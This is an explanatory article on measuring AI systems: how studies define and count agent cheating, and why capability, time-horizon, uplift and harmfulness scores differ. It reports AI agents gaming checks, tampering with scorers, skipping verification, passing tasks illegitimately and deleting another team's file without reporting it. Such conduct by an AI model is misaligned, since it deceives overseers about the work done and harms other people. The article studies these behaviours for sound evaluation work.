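Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Faisal reports rates of 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

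The gap between rates of 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be noise, and it can't come from a change of test because every model faced the same 25 scenarios. The order of models with similar rates is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Readers need to know what Gray Swan means by cheating before they can compare these rates with other studies or judge what they imply about the models.

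Its definition, as Faisal describes it, covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Some people would call this cheating because the agent completed its task in a way that harmed another team, while others would call it carelessness or a destructive mistake.

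Other researchers define cheating differently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines reward hacking, the usual technical term, as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The deletion would count only if the agent did it to pass a check. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, so whether the deletion counts would depend on any instructions about other teams' files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes skipping steps meant to verify the work, which an agent could do without breaking an explicit rule.

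Looking up a solution online is another difficult case. NIST considers it a fault for an agent to use outside information beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the realistic setting they are imitating. By that standard, it may be acceptable for a coding assistant to look up a general technique, but not to find the answer to the test question. Some cases will fall in between, such as finding a forum post about a nearly identical problem.

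The choice of definition can greatly change the count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents in which users reported that AI agents had misbehaved. The project's AI classifier labelled only 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. It labelled 622 as destructive actions, the label the deleted file would probably get. Counting both as cheating would give up to 839 cases, because some incidents may have both labels. That is nearly four times as many as counting reward hacking alone.

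A definition must also specify whether to count attempts or only successes, and what to divide the count by. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in about 15 per cent of all runs, which is 37.1 per cent of the passes, the figure Kouremetis emphasises. A third figure, a "cheat propensity" of 33.0 per cent, presumably includes runs in which a model cheated but still failed.

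Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 per cent with an earlier NIST finding of cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. These figures have different denominators. Using all runs for both lowers the 37.1 per cent to about 15 per cent, which is still roughly fifty times the NIST figure. The remaining difference could come from the models, the tasks, the models' internet access or how the researchers looked for cheating.

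News reports can add to the confusion by misdescribing what a score measures. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated in each scenario, then averages those shares over the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes the results as percentages of scenarios, but Astra's 0.8 per cent can't be one, because cheating in just one of the 25 scenarios would give 4 per cent. An agent that cheated in one out of five runs in every scenario would score 20 per cent by runs and 100 per cent by scenarios.

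Even with a fixed definition, scores can differ because the test conditions differ. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although some warnings made four of the models cheat more. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Both figures can be right because the agents' behaviour changed with the conditions, as an iron rod's length changes with heat. A model's "cheating rate" therefore has no single value unless its instructions and what it has seen are specified.

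Detection is a separate problem, because evaluators can miss behaviour that clearly fits their definition. AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating and describes its rates as lower bounds. NIST presents its figures as detections by its current tool, not as definitive claims about any model. If there is a true rate, a better monitor would bring both sets of figures closer to it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: tests hidden from the agent, AI graders, and a check for changes to the test files. It found that the AI grader was highly effective "in unambiguous cases" and that the hidden tests added little. The qualification matters because in ambiguous cases the definition of cheating is incomplete, and a better detector can't complete it.

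Gray Swan publishes its results for each model in each environment, so readers don't have to accept its definition as a whole. Someone who regards deleting another team's file as carelessness can leave out the environment where it happened, recalculate the averages and see whether the ranking changes.

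## Why do capability scores for the same AI model differ?

A capability score is usually the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes successfully. A program can check the answers to many of these tasks, so capability scores depend less than harmfulness scores on how a grader reads a rubric. Two scores for the same model can still be far apart, often because they come from different tasks or test conditions.

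Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 science questions correctly. Readers could take the 75 per cent as a measure of its success on those 100 questions, its success on all questions of the same kind, or its usefulness to a working scientist. The score measures the first fairly exactly, the second more roughly, and the third perhaps not at all.

### These questions or all questions like them?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average success on the benchmark's questions. Generalised accuracy is its average success across a wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark's are a sample.

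Suppose two models each score 75 on a 100-question test. Model X always gets the same 75 questions right and the same 25 wrong. Model Y has a 75 per cent chance of getting each question right. If the evaluators repeat the test, X will score 75 again, but Y could easily score 71 or 79. If they instead write 100 new questions of the same kind, either model could score 71 or 79.

Suppose the evaluators put *n* questions to a model *k* times each. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance within a question, which comes from the model's answering the same question differently each time. The standard errors are

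benchmark accuracy: √(*W*/(*nk*))

generalised accuracy: √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)).

For X, *B* is 0.1875 (0.75 × 0.25) and *W* is 0, and for Y the values are reversed. After one run, the standard error of generalised accuracy is 4.3 percentage points for both models. Ten runs reduce it to 1.4 points for Y but leave it at 4.3 for X, because finding out what else X gets wrong requires new questions. X's benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero, even after one run.

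Evaluators often calculate a single standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this is valid for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

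The publication recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest of these resembles the Rasch model but treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. Generalised accuracy is the average chance of success over that distribution. An AI whose ability is 1.5 units above the average difficulty has an 82 per cent chance of answering an average question correctly. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, its generalised accuracy is only about 75 per cent, because its chance of success falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

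Keller and colleagues tried this on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. Those intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed, but analysts can partly check these assumptions against the data.

Mixed models also separate variance between questions from variance between repeated runs of the same question. A group of AI models scored about 83 per cent both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which requires deciding whether an argument is valid. Some of the table problems were much harder than others, but the models were fairly consistent on each one. The "Formal Fallacies" questions were closer in difficulty, but the models were less consistent when given the same question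 again. More of the uncertainty in the "Formal Fallacies" score is therefore noise that repeated runs would reduce.

Neither method determines which questions count as similar. GPQA-Diamond, one of the three benchmarks, contains difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and NIST reports that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of biology and physics questions right but 70 per cent of chemistry questions. Its generalised accuracy is 88 per cent if chemistry makes up a tenth of the question population and 80 per cent if it makes up half. The statistics can't show which proportion is correct, because that depends on what someone means by "science questions".

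### Right once or right every time?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report two very different scores for the same models on the same questions. Their Google benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

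The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a question family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4 per cent, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

We can't work out one of these figures from the other. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. If each answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the model would pass 61 per cent of families (0.97¹⁶). If it got every answer wrong in 3 per cent of families and every other answer right, it would pass 97 per cent. The actual average lies between these extremes, so the mistakes cluster in certain families. But each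 of the five models solved every family at least once, so no family was completely beyond them.

The 97 and the 86 per cent are therefore values of two different measurands, rather than conflicting measurements of one. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and can check the answer needs to know how often it is right on a single try. A company that wants software to read thousands of forms without supervision may care more about consistency, especially if a few mistakes would force it to check every form. Asking whether a model "can" count coffee mugs causes confusion because "can" doesn't specify whether the model has to succeed once, usually or always. This ambiguity matters most for the weaker models. The worst solved nearly every family at least once but was consistently right on fewer than a fifth.

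Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistent success, while psychometricians use it to mean consistent results, whether right or wrong. If a model miscounted the mugs as three every time, psychometricians would call it perfectly reliable, but Kelly and colleagues would call it completely unreliable.

The 86 per cent is also different from a third property, reliability on simple tasks in general. An original question qualified only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could relate to it, and that a mistake by a leading model would be shocking. These rules are sensible for finding weaknesses, but they exclude most of the simple tasks that models always get right. If only 100 of 1,000 families of simple questions passed this filter, a model that was consistently right on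 86 of those 100, and on all the rest, would be consistently right on 98.6 per cent of simple families.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. If someone wants to know how reliably a model follows written instructions, visual perception is an influence property, and the overall score is a poor guide.

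### A score in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit research group in California, scores a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model has a given chance, usually 50 per cent, of completing. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, not the time the AI takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the AI the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success to the human time *t*:

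log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, α depends on how capable the AI is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the 50 per cent horizon the left side is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). If β is 0.6 and α is 4.14, the 50 per cent horizon is 120 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is 24 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, so a newspaper could fairly say that this AI can do two-hour tasks or that it can do 24-minute tasks.

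An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's estimated horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In NIST's terms, much of the variance was between tasks, so retrying would help with only some of them.

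An AI's time horizon depends on whose time METR counts. The people METR hires are skilled but new to the project. If a contractor needs two hours for a repair that a regular employee would finish in 30 minutes, an AI that can just manage it has a two-hour horizon based on the contractor's time and a half-hour horizon based on the employee's. METR warns that its figures probably overstate how long the work takes someone who already knows the project.

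METR calculates the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours, and someone who gives up after eight hours isn't counted. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human timings for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

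ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the best models' horizon, which METR also reports, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if, for example, METR had given the harder tasks to faster people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

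The steps on the scale may not be equal either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose as the time humans needed went from about 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold. Michell's worry about reading scores applies here too, since equal units of time aren't necessarily equal units of capability.

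### When the set of tasks changes

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-scored some older models. METR (2026) gives these 50 per cent horizons, in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
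| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and GPT-4's fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. Some of the difference was noise, and a small part came from new software for running the tests. METR also thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better set of tasks.

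Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so changing the distribution changes the quantity being measured. METR chose its tasks by general principles, without an exact rule for which tasks belonged. If it had fixed the population first, any difference between two random samples of tasks would be noise. Without a fixed population, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5's extra 76 minutes comes from random sampling and how much from a change in what was measured. METR concluded that the update had shown the importance of defining the distribution of tasks.

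The uncertainty grew as models improved. When an AI completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success would fall to 50 per cent, lies beyond the longest tasks, and estimating it is partly guesswork. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks and that their human times were more often guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more. The analysis also mattered more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

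In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. The rapid growth is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the unit. The exact horizons are less certain because the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

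Scores on long tasks can also be too high because some runs pass illegitimately. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes for this reason, on tasks of more than eight hours in the previous set. An AI that appeared to succeed half the time would therefore have succeeded at most 42 per cent of the time. Adding more tasks of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of how often AI can satisfy the scoring program, rather than how often it can complete the tasks legitimately.

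METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that a program can check, but the November update added some that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. These findings are compatible because the index doesn't measure work at Epoch. A manager deciding whether to delegate a report to a model should therefore look at its work rather than its index score.

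### Do errors in an evaluation multiply?

Evaluating an AI agent takes several stages. Someone has to write tasks, often with another AI playing the customer, and a person or program has to judge the result. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes that faults at each stage multiply:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended capability, V₂ is how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ is how well graders agree with an independent standard. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, total validity is at most their product, 0.42, far below their average of 0.75. The agent's own steps are not factors in this product, so a task with 50 steps isn't automatically less valid than one with five. Length would matter if a grader had to judge every step. A grader with a 98 per cent chance of judging each step correctly has only a 67 per cent chance of judging all 20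 steps correctly, if the mistakes are independent.

The formula is plausible in the special case where each stage depends only on the one before and all the relations are linear. The correlation between the first stage and the last is then the product of the correlations between adjacent stages. But the three factors aren't all correlations. V₁ is defined by the distance between two distributions of tasks, V₂ measures agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and V₃ measures agreement between graders. In his paper, William Caban supports the formula by analogy with signals that lose strength at each stage, and he calls it a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem.

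It also can't limit how close a score is to the truth, because errors can cancel. Suppose an agent would succeed with 60 of 100 real customers. The simulated customers are more difficult, so it succeeds with only 50. The grader passes all 50 successes and 10 of the failures. The score is 60, which is correct, though two stages were faulty. Such cancellation is unreliable, since it might not happen for the next agent. But a bound on validity needs a definition of total validity that specifies whether such a score counts as valid, and the derivation doesn't include one.

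The figures Caban puts into the formula are even rougher. One comes from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, where an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Caban subtracts this from 1 to get a V₁ of 0.62, although V₁ is defined as a distance between distributions. Caban then applies that value to the benchmark's retail tasks. The 38 per cent is more informative by itself, because a score that an agent can earn by doing nothing partly measures something other than skill.

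Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark, because V₃ was missing every time. Three of the four benchmarks used a fixed rule as the grader, and a fixed rule always gives identical answers the same grade. Such grading can be reliable without being valid. For example, a rule that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains the word "Paris" will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

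When there are two graders, the usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each pass 90 per cent of answers at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.17 when they actually agree on 85 per cent. In one study that Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. An AI grader agreed with each of them at 0.57, and a grader that searched for matching text did so at 0.05, barely better than chance. If one laboratory used the AI grader and another used the text-matching grader, they could report very different scores for the same agent even if neither made a calculation error.

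### How much difference does the AI make?

Some evaluators measure uplift, the difference an AI makes to what people can do. This brings the score closer to what an employer or regulator wants to know, but makes the measurand harder to define. Uplift depends on who the people are, what they are doing, and what they are allowed to use when they don't have the AI. The same assistant may help people a lot compared with pen and paper, a little compared with a search engine, and not at all compared with last year's assistant.

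In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of this kind with experienced software developers working on projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19 per cent. Randomisation makes it unlikely that this slowdown came from developers choosing to use AI on harder tasks.

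The trial's result answers a narrow question well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI cuts a newcomer's time on a task from 10 hours to 6, but raises an expert's from 4 hours to 4.8. A team of one newcomer and one expert would save 23 per cent of its total time, while a team of one newcomer and nine experts would take 7 per cent longer. "The effect of AI on programmers" could be either figure, or anything in between, depending on the team. It also depends on the AI. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, so the trial doesn't show how much models that can do a week's work would help.

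Better AI has also made the trial harder to repeat. METR's February progress report (2026) describes distortions that arise because developers expect AI to speed up particular tasks. If developers keep those tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, the remaining tasks will understate AI's benefit. The trial then measures uplift on the tasks people are willing to do without AI rather than on their work as a whole.

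The other problem is that many developers now have several agents working on different tasks at once. If three tasks run side by side from nine until noon, each takes three hours by the clock, but the developer spends only three hours on all of them. The time per task is three hours if it means elapsed time, and one hour if it means the developer's time divided among the tasks. The two definitions gave the same answer when developers did one task at a time.

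### Noise, wrong targets and unsettled ones

Several of these cases involve more than one fault, but most have a main one.

| What differs | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Model Y scores 75 on one run and 71 on the next | Noise |
| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could be 5.3 or 66 hours | Mostly noise, from too few long tasks |
| An AI's success rate falls when reviewers reject illegitimate passes | Wrong target |
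| An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks | Wrong target |
| GPT-5's horizon is 138 minutes on old tasks and 214 on new ones | Noise and an unsettled target, in unknown proportions |
| A model "can" do 97% or 86% of simple tasks | Unsettled target |
| AI speeds up one team of programmers and slows down another | Unsettled target |

A mistake in the human times would fit none of these descriptions. If every time were wrong by the same factor, the mistake would be a calibration error, like a misprinted scale on a thermometer.

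In most of the unsettled cases, the unclear part is the set of tasks, the people or the number of tries, not whether a particular answer is right. Evaluators can often resolve this by stating what they used. That is easier than settling what "harmful" means, because someone who cares about consistency has no reason to object when someone else reports success on a single try.

This advantage may not last. As models complete nearly all the tasks that a program can check, evaluators are turning to work that someone has to judge, for example by deciding whether a new evaluation is useful. Caban's survey of 55 papers shows that graders tend to agree less when they have to make such judgements. Caban and three AI graders agreed well on which statistic each paper had used to report agreement, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.83. On whether that statistic suited the study, the coefficient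 was only 0.54, and their estimates of the share of papers that had used an unsuitable statistic ranged from 61 to 84 per cent.

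## How could an AI score be reported with both faults in view?

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to report how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. It collects the chatbot's answers to 400 randomly chosen requests and has an AI grader mark each one. The chatbot company's policy forbids "harmful" answers without defining the word, and its writers accept three definitions as fair.

The broad definition counts an answer as harmful if it could help the worst reader injure someone. The middle definition counts such an answer only if it adds something that isn't on an ordinary product label. The narrow definition also requires some sign that the user wants to hurt someone. If labels already warn people not to mix the two household cleaners, the answer that names them is harmful only under the broad definition. The grader marks 120 answers as harmful under the broad definition, 84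 under the middle one and 48 under the narrow one, which gives scores of 30, 21 and 12 per cent.

### A budget in percentage points

The laboratory first treats "the percentage of harmful answers" as a single, loosely defined measurand with a central value of 21. If every value from 12 to 30 is equally reasonable, the definition contributes 18/√12, or 5.2 percentage points, to the uncertainty. The choice of requests contributes √(0.21 × 0.79/400), or 2.0 points. Repeat grading contributes 1.0 point because the grader is slightly stricter on some runs than on others. The laboratory combines the three with the same root-sum-of-squares formula as for the steel sheet.

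| Source | All three definitions | Ten times as many answers | Middle definition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "harmful" | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Choice of requests | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Repeat grading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Combined | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Grading 4,000 answers instead of 400 lowers the total only to 5.3 points. Settling on the middle definition lowers it to 2.3 points and may require only a meeting.

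Suppose the company will release the chatbot only if less than 28 per cent of its answers are harmful. Laboratories often report an interval of two standard uncertainties on either side of the result, which here runs from about 10 to 32 per cent. The 28 per cent limit falls inside that interval, so the company can't tell whether the chatbot passes. With the middle definition, the interval runs from about 16 to 26 per cent and the chatbot appears to pass.

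### What the experts find

The company chooses the middle definition and asks experts to apply it to all 400 answers. We assume the experts settle every borderline case, so each answer has one correct mark. They find 60 harmful answers, or 15 per cent.

| | Experts say harmful | Experts say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says harmful | 54 | 30 |
| Grader says harmless | 6 | 310 |

The 30 false alarms share an alarming tone. One answer warns in capital letters that a mixture can kill, but contains only what is on the label. The grader responded partly to tone, so its score was six points too high.

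Nothing in the budget revealed this error. The choice of requests can't explain it, because the experts and the grader marked the same answers. Repeat grading didn't expose it, because the grader reacted to alarming words in much the same way each time. Comparing the three definitions didn't expose it either, since the same grader applied them all.

Real graders make similar mistakes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models. The measured rates of harmful answers ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, while a human annotator found 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 for the other. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 of the second model's answers that the annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons.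 The range of measured rates therefore includes plain mistakes as well as different definitions, so it would be wrong to enter all of it in an uncertainty budget as definitional.

A reliability coefficient would not have revealed the false alarms either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct marks were known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the grader's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, even though the grader had accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing points. The coefficient depended mainly on how Zhu had put the answers together. Zhu recommends reporting how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. In the invented example, the grader wrongly flagged 30 of 340 harmless answers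 (8.8 per cent) and missed 6 of 60 harmful ones (10 per cent).

The laboratory can use these two rates to correct the grader's scores on new answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for uncertainty in the rates. If the grader marks 4,000 new answers from the same chatbot and again flags 21 per cent, the method gives a corrected score of 15 per cent with a standard error of 1.9 points. Grading a million new answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.8 points, because the experts' 400 marks would still be the only evidence of how often the grader is wrong.

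The laboratory would need separate error rates for another chatbot, because reusing the first chatbot's rates could reverse a comparison. Suppose a second chatbot writes more calmly, so the grader wrongly flags only 2 per cent of its harmless answers but still catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. If 18 per cent of its answers are harmful, the grader flags 17.8 per cent. Correcting this with the first chatbot's error rates gives 11 per cent. The second chatbot looks safer than the first, whose rate is 15 per cent, even though a larger share of its answers are harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind when AI graders marked two real models' answers to biology questions.

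The grader's mistakes also affect the definitional part of the budget. If its error rates were the same under all three definitions, the corrected scores would be 26, 15 and 4 per cent. The definitional part would rise from 5.2 to 6.4 points, and the broad score would drop just below the company's limit. But the rates may well differ, because an alarming answer that is a false alarm under the middle definition may be harmful under the broad one. The experts would therefore have to check the grader separately under each definition.

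### One interval or three scores?

As with the steel sheet, combining the sources into one figure treats the definition as a random quantity. But people chose the three definitions, and scoring more of them would not bring the laboratory closer to a true definition.

The figure of 5.2 points also assumes that every value from 12 to 30 is equally likely. If only the three actual scores are possible, and they are equally likely, the definitional part is 7.3 points and the total is 7.7. More data would not show which calculation is right. In *Definitional Uncertainty*, a talk at Cambridge, Mari (2016) asked whether such a quantity is uncertain or vague. If "harmful" is vague, there may be no true value for the interval to contain.

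Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a rule for such cases. Researchers can treat test questions and different wordings of the instructions as samples, average over them and include their variation in the standard error. If researchers deliberately choose something, such as a scoring method, they should report how much that choice changes the result beside the main estimate. Different wordings count as samples only if they measure the same construct and keep the same rubric. The three definitions of "harmful" don't meet this condition, so by Messing's rule the laboratory should report their scores separately:

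| Definition | AI grader's score | Standard uncertainty, in points | Experts' score | Below the 28% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30% | 2.5 | Not checked | Probably not |
| Middle | 21% | 2.3 | 15% | Yes |
| Narrow | 12% | 1.9 | Not checked | Probably |

This is more useful than "21 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 5.7 points", because readers can see which scores nobody has checked and that the decision may depend on the definition. But the company can advertise the 12 per cent and leave out the rest. That would be harder if the laboratory had named one main definition before grading began.

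The laboratory can still use the combined figure to see that it should work on the definition before collecting more answers. The figure can also be useful to someone who has to predict which definition another person will choose. Suppose a regulator will adopt one of the three next year, and an insurer thinks each is equally likely. Because the insurer can give each definition a probability, it can include the 7.3 points in a forecast of the chatbot's official score. Those points describe the insurer's uncertainty about the regulator's choice, though, and would disappear as soon as the regulator decided.

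### Who decides which definitions are acceptable?

The size of the definitional part depends heavily on who draws up the list of definitions. Adding a fourth definition that gave 40 per cent would have raised it from 5.2 points to 8.1, while dropping the broad definition would have lowered it to 2.6. A company could therefore make its score look more certain by consulting only people who already agree.

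The JCGM vocabulary's entry for definitional uncertainty doesn't specify who should judge which readings are reasonable. Maul and colleagues say that how well a measurand must be defined depends on the purpose of the measurement, which at least gives the laboratory a way to shorten the list of readings. Here the purpose is to compare the score with a limit, and whoever set the limit must have had some idea of what they were limiting. If they chose 28 per cent after scoring older chatbots under the broad definition, only the broad score is comparable, so the company can't pass the chatbot by switching to the middle definition.

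If nobody remembers how the limit was set, the company has to choose a new definition and limit together. It could ask the people who wrote the policy, but they may never have had an exact meaning in mind, and they work for the company whose product is being judged. It seems sensible to include outsiders, to agree on the list of possible definitions before anyone sees the scores, and to publish the reasons for rejecting any of them. Researchers often don't choose a definition themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful behaviour in language models and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Many of the others took one from earlier work or let the grading model decide what counted as harmful.

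### Separating graders, answers and rubrics

Generalizability theory lets psychometricians study several sources of variation at once. Lee Cronbach, who helped to introduce construct validity, published it with three colleagues in 1972. It takes the single error term in the traditional formula O = T + E and divides it among sources such as graders, questions and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to human and AI graders of a Chinese language exam.

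To use it here, the laboratory would have several graders apply every rubric to every answer. Suppose it adds graders B and C to the original grader, A, and gets these percentages:

| Definition | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| Middle | 21 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| Narrow | 12 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Average | 21 | 18 | 21 | 20 |

The definitions account for 82 per cent of the variation among the nine scores, measured by squared distances from the overall average of 20. Differences in the graders' average strictness account for 5 per cent. The other 13 per cent comes from an interaction, meaning the effect of changing the definition depends on the grader. Grader C's score falls by 6 points from the broad definition to the narrow one, while the others' scores fall by 18. A and C have the same average, so the laboratory would miss this difference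 if it compared only the graders' averages.

A full analysis would also estimate how much the answers vary and how each grader's marks depend on the particular answer. The laboratory could then predict what it would gain by adding answers or graders. In a real study of 141 answers from a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences among three AI graders accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score. Interactions between graders and answers added 16.7 per cent, and different wordings of the instructions by themselves added less than 0.5 per cent. The wordings all had to keep the same rubric, so that small figure doesn't show that definitions hardly matter.

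The choice of grader can matter much less when the rubric includes a correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports a 2026 experiment in which the choice of grader contributed only 0.2 per cent of the variance when graders marked exams using detailed marking schemes. Without the schemes, the graders agreed less. A marking scheme for "harmful" is harder to write because there is usually no official answer to include.

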